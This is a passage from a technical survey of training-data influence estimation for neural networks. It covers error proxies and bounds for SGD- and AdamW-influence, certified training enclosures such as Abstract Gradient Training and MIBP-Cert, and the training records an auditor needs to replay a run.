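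A short window also covers only part of the training that follows an example. Suppose the medical web page entered training at step 1,000 of 30,000. A 100-step window can give an accurate estimate of the page's effect on the model at step 1,100. But the auditor is asking about the model at step 30,000, and the estimate does not show whether the remaining 28,900 steps erased, preserved or amplified that effect.

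### The closed-form error proxy

Measuring the error directly takes a replay for every example, so Deng and colleagues looked for a formula that signals a large error using only the original run. They begin with an error recursion for AdamW. Let $U_t$ be the amount that the optimizer subtracts from the parameters at step $t$. As in the derivation of AdamW-influence, $s=0$ is the actual run, $s=1$ is the run without the example, and a dot marks the derivative at $s=0$. The linear estimate of the shift is $\dot\theta_t$, and its error is

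$$e_t = [\theta_t(1)-\theta_t(0)] - \dot\theta_t$$

Each step subtracts a residual $r_t$ from this error, equal to the true change in the update minus its linear estimate:

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - r_t, \qquad r_t = [U_t(1)-U_t(0)] - \dot U_t$$

The residual depends partly on the error already present, because an error in the parameters changes the next update. To first order, this part is $A_t e_t$, where the matrix $A_t$ describes how the update responds to a shift in the parameters. The rest, $r_t(0)$, is the new error that the step would add if there were none before it. Solving for the end of the run gives

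$$e_T \approx -\sum_{t=t^*}^{T-1}\big[(I-A_{T-1})\cdots(I-A_{t+1})\big]\,r_t(0)$$

This has the same form as the SGD equation, with $A_t$ in place of $\eta_t H_t$.

What remains is the size of $r_t(0)$. For parameter $i$, the update is $\eta_t$ times a fraction, $\hat m_{t,i}/(\sqrt{\hat v_{t,i}}+\varepsilon)$, and the new error is about half the second derivative of that update with respect to $s$. Differentiating the fraction twice produces four terms, and Deng and colleagues keep the two that they expect to dominate. With $c_{t,i}$ for entry $i$ of $H_t\dot\theta_t$, which is the predicted change in that parameter's gradient, the size is

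$$|r_{t,i}(0)| \sim \frac{\eta_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_{t,i}}}\left(\|\dot\theta_t\|^2 + \frac{c_{t,i}^2}{\sqrt{\hat v_{t,i}}}\right)$$

The term with $\|\dot\theta_t\|^2$ comes from the third derivative of the loss, so SGD has an equivalent term. The term with $c_{t,i}^2$ comes from AdamW's division by the square root of its running average of squared gradients. Deng and colleagues get the proxy by replacing the product of matrices with the identity and adding up the residuals.

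The test replayed training without each of the 4,992 examples in turn, for the MLP and the CNN at learning rates of $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-4}$. These replays gave rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.89 between the proxy and the length of the true error vector.

That is a strong result for a quantity that needs no retraining, but part of the correlation may simply reflect when each example was used. Each correlation pools examples from all 78 steps. An example used early has more residuals to add up, so its proxy and its true error both tend to be larger. Counting the steps that remain after each example is used might therefore also give a fairly high correlation. The published test does not include a correlation among examples from the same batch, which would show how much the proxy adds beyond that count.

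### Why the proxy is not a bound

The symbol $\sim$ in the formula means "of the order of", and the constant it leaves out can make a large difference. In the one-parameter example with a learning rate of 0.01, changing the later gradients from $-\theta^2/2$ to $-5\theta^2$ raises the error after 100 steps from 0.5% to 5% of the estimate. The SGD equivalent of the proxy, a sum of $\eta_t\|\dot\theta_t\|^2$, stays the same because neither the predicted shift nor the learning rate has changed. To find the missing constant, the auditor would have to bound the third derivative of the loss.

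Even with the right constant, the proxy can be too small. In the original example at a learning rate of 0.1, the correct residual for a shift of 0.1 is $0.1 \times 0.1^2/2 = 0.0005$ per step, which adds up to 0.05 over 100 steps, but the true error is 0.099. The sum is too small because it uses the predicted shift, which stays at 0.1, while the true shift nearly doubles and the true residual nearly quadruples. The derivation neglects the higher-order terms that account for this growth, and they matter most when the estimate is already bad.

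Replacing the product of matrices with the identity causes a separate problem. Deng and colleagues justify this step by assuming that each $A_t$ is small, but the product of many factors close to the identity can still be far from it, as the growth in the arithmetic experiments showed. A factor of 1.004 per step compounds to about 1.4 over a 78-step run, which is close enough to 1, but over 5,000 steps it would multiply an early error by hundreds of millions. In a direction with positive curvature, the proxy errs the other way by counting errors that later training has already removed.

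The formula also misses the error at the step where the example is removed. The parameters have not yet moved there, so $\dot\theta_{t^*}$ is zero and the formula gives zero. For SGD that is correct, but AdamW's update is not linear in the gradient. Suppose the batch gradient for some parameter is 1 at the first step of training, and the removed example contributes 1.5 of it. AdamW moves the parameter down by about $\eta$. Without the example, the gradient would be $-0.5$ and AdamW would move the parameter up by about $\eta$, so the true shift is about $2\eta$. The linear estimate is zero, because a very small change in the gradient would not change its sign. If the run ended there, the proxy would also be zero, and no constant multiple of it would bound the error.

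Then there are the approximations that the derivation leaves out. When a method replaces the true Hessian $H_t$ with an outer-product version $\tilde H_t$, the SGD error recursion gains an extra term:

$$e_{t+1} = (I-\eta_t H_t)\,e_t - \eta_t\,(H_t-\tilde H_t)\,\hat\delta_t - \eta_t\, q_t$$

The Hessian error is proportional to the gap, whereas $q_t$ is roughly proportional to its square. Removing a smaller contribution therefore makes $q_t$ smaller relative to the estimate, but the Hessian error remains the same fraction of it. The proxy's formula also omits the error from masking. Because the proxy measures error in the parameters, the auditor would still have to bound the effect of that error on the model's output, including any error from treating the output as linear.

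All the tests of the proxy used small MNIST classifiers trained for 78 steps, where most of these problems cannot grow much. The proxy could still help an auditor who can run a few replays decide which examples to check. A certificate would need a guaranteed upper limit on $q_t$ at every point the altered run could reach, and would have to carry that limit through every later step.

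## Guaranteed bounds computed along the training run

A proof can turn the error recursion into a certificate by bounding the estimate's error, using constants that limit how fast gradients and Hessians change. Alternatively, it can bound the altered run, which puts the true influence in a known range regardless of the estimate. The published error bounds for deep networks are far too large to use. Bounds on the altered run can be small enough to use, but so far only for small models or the last layers of larger ones.

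### Theorems about the estimator's error

Hara and colleagues proved an error bound for SGD-influence when the loss is strongly convex. Suppose every example's loss has curvature between $\lambda$ and $\Lambda$ in every direction, with $\lambda$ above zero, and no learning rate exceeds $1/\Lambda$. For an example that the run uses once, at step $t^*$, define

$$h(a) = \frac{\eta_{t^*}}{b}\,\|\nabla\ell(\theta_{t^*},z^*)\|\prod_{t=t^*+1}^{T-1}(1-\eta_t a)$$

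This is the length that the first shift would have at the end of the run if every later step had curvature $a$. The bound on the distance between the true gap and the estimated one is

$$\|\delta_T-\hat\delta_T\| \le \sqrt{2\,\big(h(\lambda)^2+h(\Lambda)^2\big)}$$

For logistic regression with a penalty, an auditor could compute every term in the bound. The penalty gives $\lambda$, the sizes of the feature vectors limit $\Lambda$, and the rest comes from the training log. The bound shrinks as training continues because each later step damps the disturbance.

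The bound for SGD-influence is still too loose to be useful. Each later step leaves at most a fraction $1-\eta_t\lambda$ of the gap, so the true gap is never longer than $h(\lambda)$. Estimating zero for every example would therefore guarantee an error of at most $h(\lambda)$, while the bound for SGD-influence is at least $\sqrt2\,h(\lambda)$. In the four-step least-squares example, the curvatures run from 1 to 4, with $h(1)=1.02$ and $h(4)=0.30$. The theorem gives an error bound of 1.5 for an estimate of $-0.68$ that is exact.

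For non-convex losses, Hara and colleagues assume that gradients have length at most $L$, that curvature is at most $\Lambda$, and that the Hessian changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance. (They write $G$ and $L$ for what are here $L$ and $M$.) With a constant learning rate of order $\gamma/\sqrt T$, the error is at most

$$e^{\,O(\gamma\Lambda\sqrt T)}\;\frac{\gamma^2\,T\,L^2M}{\Lambda}$$

Up to constants, $\gamma\sqrt T$ is the total learning rate $\eta T$, so the bound grows exponentially with $\eta T$. An auditor can't compute the bound's value without knowing the constant hidden by the $O$ in the exponent.

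The error recursion gives a version with no hidden constants. Let $\rho=\eta L/b$ be the largest possible first shift and $a=1+\eta\Lambda$ the most that one step can stretch the gap. Here $\Lambda$ has to limit negative curvature as well as positive. After $k$ steps the gap is at most $\rho a^k$, so that step adds an error of at most $\eta M(\rho a^k)^2/2$, which later steps can also stretch. Adding up the errors from $n$ later steps gives

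$$\|e_T\| \le \frac{M\rho^2}{2\Lambda}\,a^{\,n-1}\,(a^{\,n}-1)$$

With a learning rate of 0.01 and every other constant equal to 1, the first shift is at most 0.01, and the bound grows as follows:

| Later steps | Error bound | Relative to the largest first shift |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00023 | 2.3% |
| 200 | 0.0023 | 23% |
| 300 | 0.018 | 180% |
| 1,000 | 22,000 | 2 million times |

So a bound of this kind can be useful for a short run but useless for one ten times longer. It also needs values of $\Lambda$ and $M$ that hold everywhere the altered run could go, which measurements along the original run can't establish. A network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, has no finite $M$ because its gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off.

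Both theorems and this calculation assume that the run uses the example only once. If the run uses it again, the estimator's batch Hessian includes curvature that the altered run lacks. The resulting error is proportional to the gap rather than to its square, so a smaller learning rate reduces it less.

*Dynamic Influence Tracker* (Xu and Wu, 2025) estimates how much of an example's effect on the parameters arises between two training steps, $t_1$ and $t_2$. It reports error bounds for any such window without requiring a convex loss or a converged model. The estimate is the SGD-influence at $t_2$ minus the SGD-influence at $t_1$, so its error is at most the sum of the errors at those two steps. Choosing a short window late in training does not by itself make the bound tight, because the comparison run omits the example from the beginning and the error at $t_1$ already reflects all the training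 before the window. Restarting both runs from a checkpoint at $t_1$ would remove that error, but it would also change the quantity being estimated.

### A bound of two billion

Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation*, propose a method called Diff-In. It adds up the changes in influence from one step to the next and approximates each change with products of Hessians and gradients. Their error bound is

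$$\|\hat I - I\| \le 2T^2\,\ell\,(T+1)\,C + \frac{T^2 g}{N}$$

Here $T$ is the number of training steps and $N$ is the number of examples. The constant $\ell$ bounds how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move (it does not denote the loss), and $g$ bounds the gradient's length. $C$ is the farthest the parameters get from their starting point during training on any subset of the data.

For 1,000 steps, 50,000 examples and all other constants equal to 1, the first term is $2\times10^6\times1{,}001$, or about 2 billion, and the second is 20. Returning zero would again give a better guarantee, because the original and altered models both lie within $C$ of the starting point and so are at most $2C = 2$ apart.

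Tan and colleagues' bound grows with the cube of the number of steps. As they point out, this is slower than the exponential growth of the bound for SGD-influence, but it still makes their bound uninformative after a few steps. The learning rate enters the theorem only through the condition $\eta\le1$, so lowering it improves the bound only if doing so reduces $C$. They also argue that longer training does no harm in practice. When they used Diff-In to select training images from ImageNet, accuracy was 61.7%, 61.4% and 62.4% after 50, 100 and 200 epochs. But this measures whether the selected images make good training data, not how accurate the influence estimates are.

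An auditor can read $N$ and $T$ from the training log. Measuring $C$ directly would require training on every subset of the data. But if the developer clipped each batch gradient to a maximum length $g$ and trained with plain SGD, each step moved the parameters by at most $\eta_t g$, so $C$ is at most $g\sum_t\eta_t$. For logistic regression, $\ell$ has a simple upper limit. In a deep network, an auditor can measure how fast the gradient changes at particular points, but the largest value found is only a lower limit on $\ell$.

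The theorem also covers the full estimator, which requires computation proportional to $T^2$. The version that Tan and colleagues recommend uses about five checkpoints and random batches, which adds errors that the theorem doesn't include. This version does well in tests. For an image classifier on CIFAR-100, they compared the scores of each method's 30 highest-scoring examples with the results of actual retraining. The Pearson correlation was 0.752 for Diff-In and 0.665 for SGD-influence. These results support Diff-In as an estimator, but the proved bound doesn't strengthen that support.

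### Stability and the average run

Learning theory offers a bound on the effect itself. An algorithm is stable if replacing one training example can change the loss on any query only slightly. In 2016, Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Yoram Singer proved a stability bound for SGD with one example per step. If the loss is convex, its gradient has length at most $L$, and the learning rates are not too large, then the expected change in loss is at most

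$$\frac{2L^2}{N}\sum_{t}\eta_t$$

The proof bounds the distance between the two runs' parameters. At a step that uses the replaced example, the two updates can increase this distance by at most $2L\eta_t$. At any other step, both runs take a gradient step on the same convex loss, which never increases the distance. Each random draw picks the replaced example with probability $1/N$, so the expected distance at the end is at most $2L\sum_t\eta_t/N$. Multiplying this by $L$ bounds the expected change in loss.

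With $L=1$, 50,000 examples and 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, the bound is 0.004. About 82% of such runs never draw the example, so replacing it changes nothing. In a run that draws it once, the change can be as large as $2L^2\eta=0.02$, five times the average bound. Because 0.004 bounds only the average over runs, it is not a valid limit for an auditor who knows that the medical web page was in a particular batch.

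For convex losses, the same argument does limit the change in loss for a single run. The bound is the sum of the learning rates at the steps that used the example, multiplied by $L^2/b$ for removal or $2L^2/b$ for replacement. In the worked example, removing a page that the run used once changes the loss by at most 0.01. This is a real certificate for models such as logistic regression, where the sizes of the feature vectors determine $L$. A lower learning rate makes the bound smaller, and later steps that don't use the example don't increase it.

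In a non-convex model, a step on the same batch can push the two runs apart, so the argument fails. Hardt, Recht and Singer also proved a non-convex version for learning rates that fall in proportion to $1/t$, but that bound is also an average over runs. Differential privacy, which developers usually achieve by adding random noise during training, has a similar limitation. It bounds how much one example can change the probability of each outcome, but does not determine what would have happened with the particular noise drawn.

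### Abstract Gradient Training

For a guarantee about one run of a non-convex model, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, track a lower and an upper limit for every parameter. The resulting box contains every model that training could produce if someone removed up to $k$ examples from each batch. The data order, starting parameters and settings stay fixed, as they do in a trajectory-specific comparison. At the start, the box is a single point. Each training step then goes as follows:

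1. Run every example in the batch through the network, using ranges in place of numbers. If a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and its input between 2 and 3, their product lies between 1.8 and 3.3.
2. Work backwards from the loss in the same way. This gives a range for each entry of each example's gradient, valid for every model in the current box.
3. For each parameter, find the largest and smallest batch averages that removing $k$ examples could produce. The upper limit $\Delta_U$ is the average of the $b-k$ largest upper limits, and $\Delta_L$ is the average of the $b-k$ smallest lower limits.
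4. Update the box, pairing each end with the gradient that moves it outwards:

$$[\theta_L,\ \theta_U]\ \longrightarrow\ [\theta_L-\eta\,\Delta_U,\ \ \theta_U-\eta\,\Delta_L]$$

The box is sound, meaning that it contains every model that an allowed removal could produce, because each operation keeps all the possible values. It may also contain many models that no removal could produce. For instance, the calculation can drop one example to get the worst case for one parameter and a different example for another.

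The least-squares example can be worked by hand. Every batch contains all four points, training starts at $\theta=0$ with a learning rate of 0.1, and one point may be removed. The gradient of a point $(x,y)$ is $x^2\theta-xy$.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $\theta$ before the step | 0 | 0.200 to 0.633 |
| Gradient of each $(1,1)$ | −1 | −0.800 to −0.367 |
| Gradient of $(2,2)$ | −4 | −3.200 to −1.467 |
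| Gradient of $(2,7)$ | −14 | −13.200 to −11.467 |
| Average of any three | −6.333 to −2.000 | −5.733 to −0.733 |
| $\theta$ after the step | 0.200 to 0.633 | 0.273 to 1.207 |

In the first step, dropping $(2,7)$ leaves an average of $-6/3=-2$ and dropping one of the $(1,1)$ points leaves $-19/3=-6.333$, so actual removals produce both ends of the first range. After two steps, the original run reaches 0.875, while actual removals give 0.360 without $(2,7)$, 0.960 without $(2,2)$ and 1.077 without one of the $(1,1)$ points. The box is already wider than necessary because its lower end combines a parameter of 0.2 with gradients for a parameter of 0.633, and no run can have both at once.

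When examples are replaced rather than removed, a new example could have an arbitrarily large gradient. Sosnin and colleagues therefore clip every entry of every example's gradient to between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$, so $k$ replacements can add at most $k\kappa$ to the sum. In the example with $\kappa=5$, clipping turns $-14$ into $-5$, and the first step leads to 0.275 instead of 0.5. Replacing one point with any other could then lead to any value from 0.025 to 0.375. The guarantee holds only for a model that the developer trained with this clipping. It could be used to check whether the model would still give the wrong dose if the medical web page had been corrected instead of removed.

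### From an enclosure to a certificate

Once the box is known, step 1 of the procedure also gives limits $m_L$ and $m_U$ on any chosen output of the model. The true influence of any allowed removal then lies between $m_L-m(\theta_T)$ and $m_U-m(\theta_T)$. For an estimate $\hat I$, the error is at most the distance to the farther end of this range:

$$|\hat I-I| \le \max\big\{\,\hat I-(m_L-m(\theta_T)),\ \ (m_U-m(\theta_T))-\hat I\,\big\}$$

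In the example, with the parameter as the output, the range is $0.273-0.875=-0.602$ to $1.207-0.875=0.332$. The metagradient with respect to the weight of $(2,7)$ predicts that removing this point would change the parameter by $-0.375$. The certified error is therefore at most $0.332+0.375=0.707$. The true effect is $-0.515$, so the actual error is 0.140.

This certificate cannot establish whether removing $(2,7)$ would raise or lower the parameter, even with more precise arithmetic. The box covers the removal of *up to* $k$ examples, including none, so it always contains the original model, and the range of influences always includes zero. The certified error is therefore never smaller than the estimate, and an enclosure of this kind can't show that an example had any influence.

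It can still show that no allowed removal would have changed the answer, if the wrong dose's margin over its nearest rival stays above zero for every model in the box. Sosnin and colleagues call such a prediction certified stable. They suggest that a service handling requests to delete personal data could keep answering queries with certified-stable predictions until the number of requests reaches $k$.

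A developer with a full training record can find the exact effect of removing one known page by replaying the run without it. Enclosures are more useful when there are too many possible removals to replay. There are about $2.6\times10^{23}$ ways to choose 10 examples out of 1,000, and a single pass of interval training covers all of them. Interval arithmetic takes up to about four times as much computation as ordinary arithmetic, but Sosnin and colleagues found that it typically added less than twice the training time.

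The estimate and the enclosure must also describe the same change. The removal rule above averages over the remaining examples, whereas the target of SGD-influence still divides by the original batch size. To check an SGD-influence estimate, an auditor would have to change step 3 to divide by the original batch size too. In the example, the range after the first step would then be 0.15 to 0.5 instead of 0.2 to 0.633.

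### Why the boxes widen

Subtracting one range from another adds their widths. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024), in *FullCert*, write this as a rule for the radius $r$ of a parameter's range, which is half its width:

$$r_{\theta_{t+1}} = r_{\theta_t} + \eta_t\, r_{\nabla_t}$$

The radius of the box can never shrink, even when training brings the models inside it closer together. On a loss with curvature 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies the true gap between two runs by 0.9. Interval arithmetic instead multiplies the radius by 1.1, because it treats the parameter and its gradient as unrelated. After 50 steps, the true gap is 0.5% of its original size, while the radius is 117 times its original size.

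A lower learning rate slows this growth, but over many steps the growth depends mainly on the total learning rate. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that certified training works best with few, small steps. They also explain how it can fail on a convex problem. Once the box includes the lowest point of the loss, models to the left of that point should move right and models to the right should move left. The gradient's range then includes both signs, so the box expands in both directions.

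Larger models make the problem worse. For a quadratic loss with Hessian $H$, the radius of parameter $i$ grows at each step by $\eta\sum_j|H_{ij}|\,r_j$. The absolute values prevent positive and negative effects from cancelling, and the sum has one term per parameter. In tests on household electricity data, Sosnin and colleagues found that wider and deeper networks had weaker guarantees and a higher learning rate made the bounds worsen faster. Larger batches helped because they diluted the effect of a fixed number of altered examples.

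Lorenz and colleagues tested FullCert by allowing every feature of every training input, and of the test input, to shift by a small amount $\epsilon$. They measured certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which every model in the box gives the right answer. Certified accuracy was 75% on a two-dimensional toy dataset called Two-Moons with $\epsilon=0.001$, and 60% on telling the digits 1 and 7 apart with $\epsilon=0.0001$. Random guessing would be right about half the time. Starting from a partly trained model raised certified accuracy, as the analysis predicts, because less of the training then ran on intervals. FullCert shows that the approach can work on a neural network, but it does not cover removing an example, which can change a batch gradient far more than a tiny shift in the inputs can.

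A formal certificate also has to account for rounding. Lorenz and colleagues note that their software runs on PyTorch, a machine-learning library that doesn't round interval endpoints outwards. They expect the effect to be negligible, but strictly speaking, the guarantee holds only for exact arithmetic, not for the computed bounds.

### Tighter boxes from mixed-integer programs

Much of the looseness comes from treating related quantities as independent. A solver can avoid this by treating the training step as a set of equations and searching for the largest and smallest value of each parameter that satisfy them. The equations need a yes-or-no variable for whether each ReLU unit is on, and they contain products of variables because unknown weights multiply unknown inputs. The resulting mixed-integer program is, in general, extremely hard to solve.

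*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2025) solves such a program exactly for each training step. In the paper's example network, two inputs between 0 and 2 feed two hidden units. The first unit computes their sum, and the second computes their difference or zero, whichever is larger. The output is the second unit minus the first. Interval arithmetic puts the output between $-4$ and 2, but the exact range is $-4$ to 0. The interval bound is too high because it combines the largest possible difference, 2, with a sum of zero, although a difference of 2 requires a sum of at least 2.

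After each step, MIBP-Cert keeps only a box and discards the relations between the parameters, because encoding the whole run would take too much computation. Sosnin and colleagues measured how much this costs. They trained a ten-parameter classifier on 128 points over 14 steps, allowed one flipped label, and added up the widths of the ten final ranges:

| Method | Total width | Time |
|---|---|---|
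| Intervals | 339.7 | 2 seconds |
| Exact program, one step at a time | 198.5 | 5 minutes |
| Exact program, five steps at a time | 52.2 | 15 hours |
| Linear approximation, whole run | 207.7 | 3 minutes |
| Exact program, whole run | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

Solving every step exactly removed less than half of the interval method's width. Most of the remaining excess came from reducing the result to a box between steps. The whole-run program gave ranges 22 times narrower than the interval method did, and some label flip produces each endpoint. Sosnin and colleagues could confirm this because there were only 128 flips to try, but trying them all would also have been an easier way to find the ranges. The whole-run program would be worth the extra computation only with many more possible changes, which would also make it harder to solve.

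### How large a model the guarantees reach

Only the interval version of Abstract Gradient Training has gone beyond toy data. Its main tests covered these cases:

| Data | What the developer trained | Change to the data |
|---|---|---|
| Household electricity use | Small networks, typically one hidden layer of 50 units | Slightly altered inputs or targets |
| MNIST digits, reduced to 32 features | Classifier for ten digits | Flipped labels |
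| OCTMNIST retina scans | Last layer of a small convolutional network | Altered inputs, labels or both |
| Driving video | Fully connected layers of a steering network | Altered steering angles |
| IMDB film reviews | Network on top of GPT-2 features | Replaced examples |

The bounds were sometimes tight enough to be informative. In the retina test, each batch had 6,000 scans, half of them showing a disease the model had not seen before. The certified accuracy stayed above the original model's accuracy until about 600 labels per batch could be wrong. None of these tests covered data removal. Sosnin and colleagues compared removal with other changes only for a logistic regression on 3,000 two-dimensional points, where removal gave the tightest bounds because it brings in no new data.

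On MNIST, Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) gave stronger guarantees than interval training in every setting compared. DPA splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and lets the models vote. Removing an example affects only one model and so changes at most one vote, which means a prediction that leads by more than two votes can't change. This argument requires no gradient analysis and works for any kind of model. However, the ensemble had 3,000 members and took about 20 hours to train, compared with a few seconds for interval training. An auditor also can't apply DPA to a single model already deployed, because the guarantee comes from training an ensemble.

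None of these results certifies the training of a language model. The film-review test comes closest, but GPT-2 only supplied input features for a smaller network. MIBP-Cert would have to solve two optimization problems per parameter at every step, or two billion per step for a model with a billion parameters. Intervals need only two numbers per parameter, but they can become too wide to be useful. Sosnin and colleagues found that the usual classification loss gives loose intervals when there are more than two classes. On MNIST, they had to reduce the images to 32 features to get useful bounds for ten classes, whereas a language model chooses among tens of thousands of possible next tokens.

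AdamW is also harder to handle than SGD. Sosnin and colleagues expect their framework to work with any first-order optimizer, but they derive it for SGD, which doesn't require dividing by a range. AdamW divides by the square root of a running average that can be very close to zero. If the range for that average includes zero, the range for the update can become enormous.

Enclosures currently work best with few trainable parameters, large batches, a low learning rate and a short run. A developer could meet these conditions by fine-tuning only the last layer of a language model for a two-way decision, such as whether to flag a prescription as unsafe. Training that layer amounts to logistic regression, which has a convex loss, so the single-run stability limit also applies. Unlike the box, this limit does not widen with every later step.

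## What training records are needed and what missing ones cost

SGD-influence, AdamW-influence and the enclosures all depend on the batches, learning rates and parameter values of one particular training run. An auditor can compute them only if the developer kept enough records to reconstruct that run. Some missing records only add computing time, because a program can regenerate them from the others. When other records are missing, several different runs are consistent with the deployed model, which limits how small any guaranteed error bound can be.

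### The complete state of a run

Each training update depends on more than the current weights. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a paper on auditing outsourced fine-tuning, lists the contents of a complete checkpoint: the trainable parameters, Adam's running averages and step counters, the state of the random-number generators, and the current positions in the learning-rate schedule and the data. With the same data, code and numerical settings, training can resume from such a checkpoint as if it had never stopped.

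The table matches each record to its place in the influence formulas, with $t^*$ for the step that used the example:

| Record | What it supplies | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Weights $\theta_t$ | The point at which to compute each gradient and Hessian | Replay from an earlier full checkpoint regenerates them |
| Optimizer state | The scaling matrices $D_t$ and $S_t$ in AdamW-influence | Replay regenerates it, but may have to start at step 0 |
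| Learning rate $\eta_t$ | The size of the first shift and every later factor $I-\eta_tH_t$ | The schedule's formula gives it; without that, the scale of the estimate is unknown |
| Data order | The step $t^*$ and the batches that came after it | The seed and loading code regenerate it; without them, many orders may fit |
| Batch membership and size | The factor $1/b$ and the examples behind each $H_t$ | As for data order |
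| Random-number state | Dropout masks and other random choices behind each gradient | Seeds regenerate it; without them, the gradients belong to a different loss |
| Code | The update rule that the formula differentiates | The formula may describe the wrong optimizer |
| Numerical settings and hardware | The rounding in each operation | Replay may drift away from the original run |

A short description of a training recipe can omit details that matter for estimating influence. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe a language model with 1.6 billion parameters that their company, Gensyn, trained so that outsiders could replay any step. The batch grew from 768 sequences to 1,152 and then to 2,304, so each sequence had a third as much weight in the average gradient at the end as at the start. On 343 of the 80,957 steps, the program scaled down the batch gradient because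 the gradient's length exceeded 1. Leaving out an example on such a step changes the scaling factor, which changes how much every other example in the batch contributes.

The program also skipped ten updates after two batches produced abnormally large gradients. An example in a skipped update usually had no influence through that update, however large its gradient. It had influence only if removing it would have brought the batch gradient below the threshold and prevented the skip.

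Finding the medical web page in such a run also takes some care, because the loading program joined documents into one long stream and cut it into windows of 4,097 tokens, which hold about three average documents each. Deleting the page from the stream would move the boundaries of every later window. To leave the rest of the run unchanged, an auditor could keep the page in place and give its tokens zero weight in the loss. But the model could still use those tokens as context for the next document in the window, so the auditor also has to decide whether to replace them with dummy text.

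Apart from the checkpoints and the data, the records take little space. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) logged 32 bytes per small batch, including the random seed, learning rate and step number, and kept a separate list of the examples in order. For a training run on Pythia 2.8B, a public language model, the log and list took 4.1 MB, while one checkpoint took 11.1 GB.

The backward procedure that Deng and colleagues specify for AdamW-influence also needs a gradient for each example, but the developer does not have to save these because a program could recompute them from the training tokens. For one typical OPEN-1B step, the gradients would take up about 3.7 TB at two bytes per number, while the 4.7 million tokens take up about 19 MB.

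### Filling gaps by replaying the run

Saving the full state after every step would also take too much space. OPEN-1B stores each weight in two bytes and each of that weight's two running averages in four, so a full state is about 16 GB. Saving every hundredth state takes about 13 TB over the whole run, while saving all of them would take 1,300 TB.

If the other records are complete, the auditor can regenerate the missing states one segment at a time, starting with the last:

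1. Load the full checkpoint at the start of the segment.
2. Rebuild each batch, restore its random seed and learning rate, run the update, and keep the resulting state in temporary storage.
3. Compare the final state with the next saved checkpoint.
4. Run the backward influence calculation through the segment, delete the temporary states, and move to the segment before it.

This repeats the training run once, in addition to the backward calculation. For a model like OPEN-1B, a 100-step segment needs about 1.6 TB of temporary storage. According to Ilyas and Engstrom, the algorithm behind MAGIC saves space by keeping only about $\log T$ states at a time, but it repeats more work, taking $T+T\log T$ training steps.

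For OPEN-1B, a typical step took 28 seconds on 48 GPUs. At the same efficiency per GPU, a single GPU would take 22 minutes for one step, 37 hours for a 100-step segment, and 3.7 years for the whole run.

For one suspect web page, the auditor can instead replay the run without it, starting from the last checkpoint before the page's first use. If the run used the page once, at a random point, the auditor must replay half the run on average. For $m$ random uses in one pass through the data, X calculates that the expected share of the run to replay is about $m/(m+1)$, which is 75% for three uses and 95% for twenty.

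X tested this kind of replay by training the finished Pythia 160M, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 3.2 1B models further while keeping full records. The replay kept every batch position but replaced each removed example with a dummy sequence that had zero weight. For Pythia 2.8B with a random 5% of the data removed, the replay matched a separate reference run in all 2.8 billion weights and in the optimizer state. The two runs shared most of their code, so the test would not have caught an error in the shared part. The replay took 3,136 seconds, almost as long as the original training, which took 3,183.

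The result also depends on how the data is removed. On Pythia 160M, X tried dropping the examples from their batches and, separately, packing the remaining examples into new batches. In all four tests, both methods produced final weights that differed from those of the replay with dummies.

All this relies on the same inputs giving the same outputs. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism (identical results each time on one machine) from reproducibility (identical results on different hardware). Most machine-learning software has a deterministic mode, but results can still differ across hardware because different processors add long sums in different orders and round along the way. In 32-bit arithmetic, $(10^8-10^8)+0.5$ gives 0.5, while $10^8+(-10^8+0.5)$ gives 0, because the representable numbers near $10^8$ are 8 apart.

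Determinism is enough for a developer who still has the original hardware and software. X's tests relied on it and used a single GPU. For outsiders, Gensyn's software fixes the order of every sum and computes each random number from the seed and a position. Its data loader also produces the same batches on any number of GPUs. With ordinary loaders, changing the number of GPUs can change the batches, so the training record also needs to include the cluster's layout.

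A replay that doesn't match the original training run exactly may still be good enough for an estimate. If it ends very close to the next checkpoint, its gradients were probably close to the original ones. But a certificate would need a proven bound on the deviation at every step in between, which the distance at the checkpoint does not provide.

### When several histories fit the same model

Replay cannot help if the auditor doesn't know what to replay. Suppose a model has one parameter, which starts at 0 and ends at 0.2. Training used two examples once each: A, with loss $(\theta-1)^2/2$, pulls the parameter toward 1, and B, with loss $(\theta+1)^2/2$, pulls it toward $-1$. The developer lost the order of the examples and the learning rates. At least two histories fit:

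| | A first | B first |
|---|---|---|
| First update | A at rate 0.5: 0 to 0.5 | B at rate 0.5: 0 to −0.5 |
| Second update | B at rate 0.2: 0.5 to 0.2 | A at rate 7/15: −0.5 to 0.2 |
| Final value without A | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Influence of A | −0.4 | −0.7 |

The surviving records are identical in both cases, so any estimator that uses only those records must return the same number $x$ for both. Since $-0.4$ and $-0.7$ are 0.3 apart, $x$ must be off by at least 0.15 in one of the cases. The best choice is the midpoint, $-0.55$, and neither more computation nor a better formula can reduce the worst-case error below 0.15.

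The smallest error bound anyone can guarantee is half the width of the range of influences over all training histories that fit the records. In this example, if B's learning rate is $\eta_B$, the parameter ends at $-\eta_B$ without A in either order, so A's influence is $-\eta_B-0.2$. If the auditor knows only that both rates were between 0 and 1, the influence could be anywhere from $-0.2$ to $-1.2$, and the smallest error bound the auditor can guarantee is 0.5.

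If the logged rates were 0.5 and then 0.2, A must have come first, because the other order would end at $-0.2$. A checkpoint saved between the two updates would also be enough to determine the order.

A certificate has to cover every training history that the auditor has not ruled out. The final weights of a large model contain billions of numbers, and perhaps only one history would reproduce them all, but this doesn't help an auditor who can't find that history. Between two of Pythia's later checkpoints, training used about a million sequences in 1,000 batches, and these could be ordered in far too many ways to try them all.

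A lost random seed is less serious if the data and the loading code survive. A 32-bit seed allows about 4.3 billion orders, and the auditor can test a candidate by replaying from one checkpoint to the next. It makes sense to try popular seeds first. (OPEN-1B used 42.)

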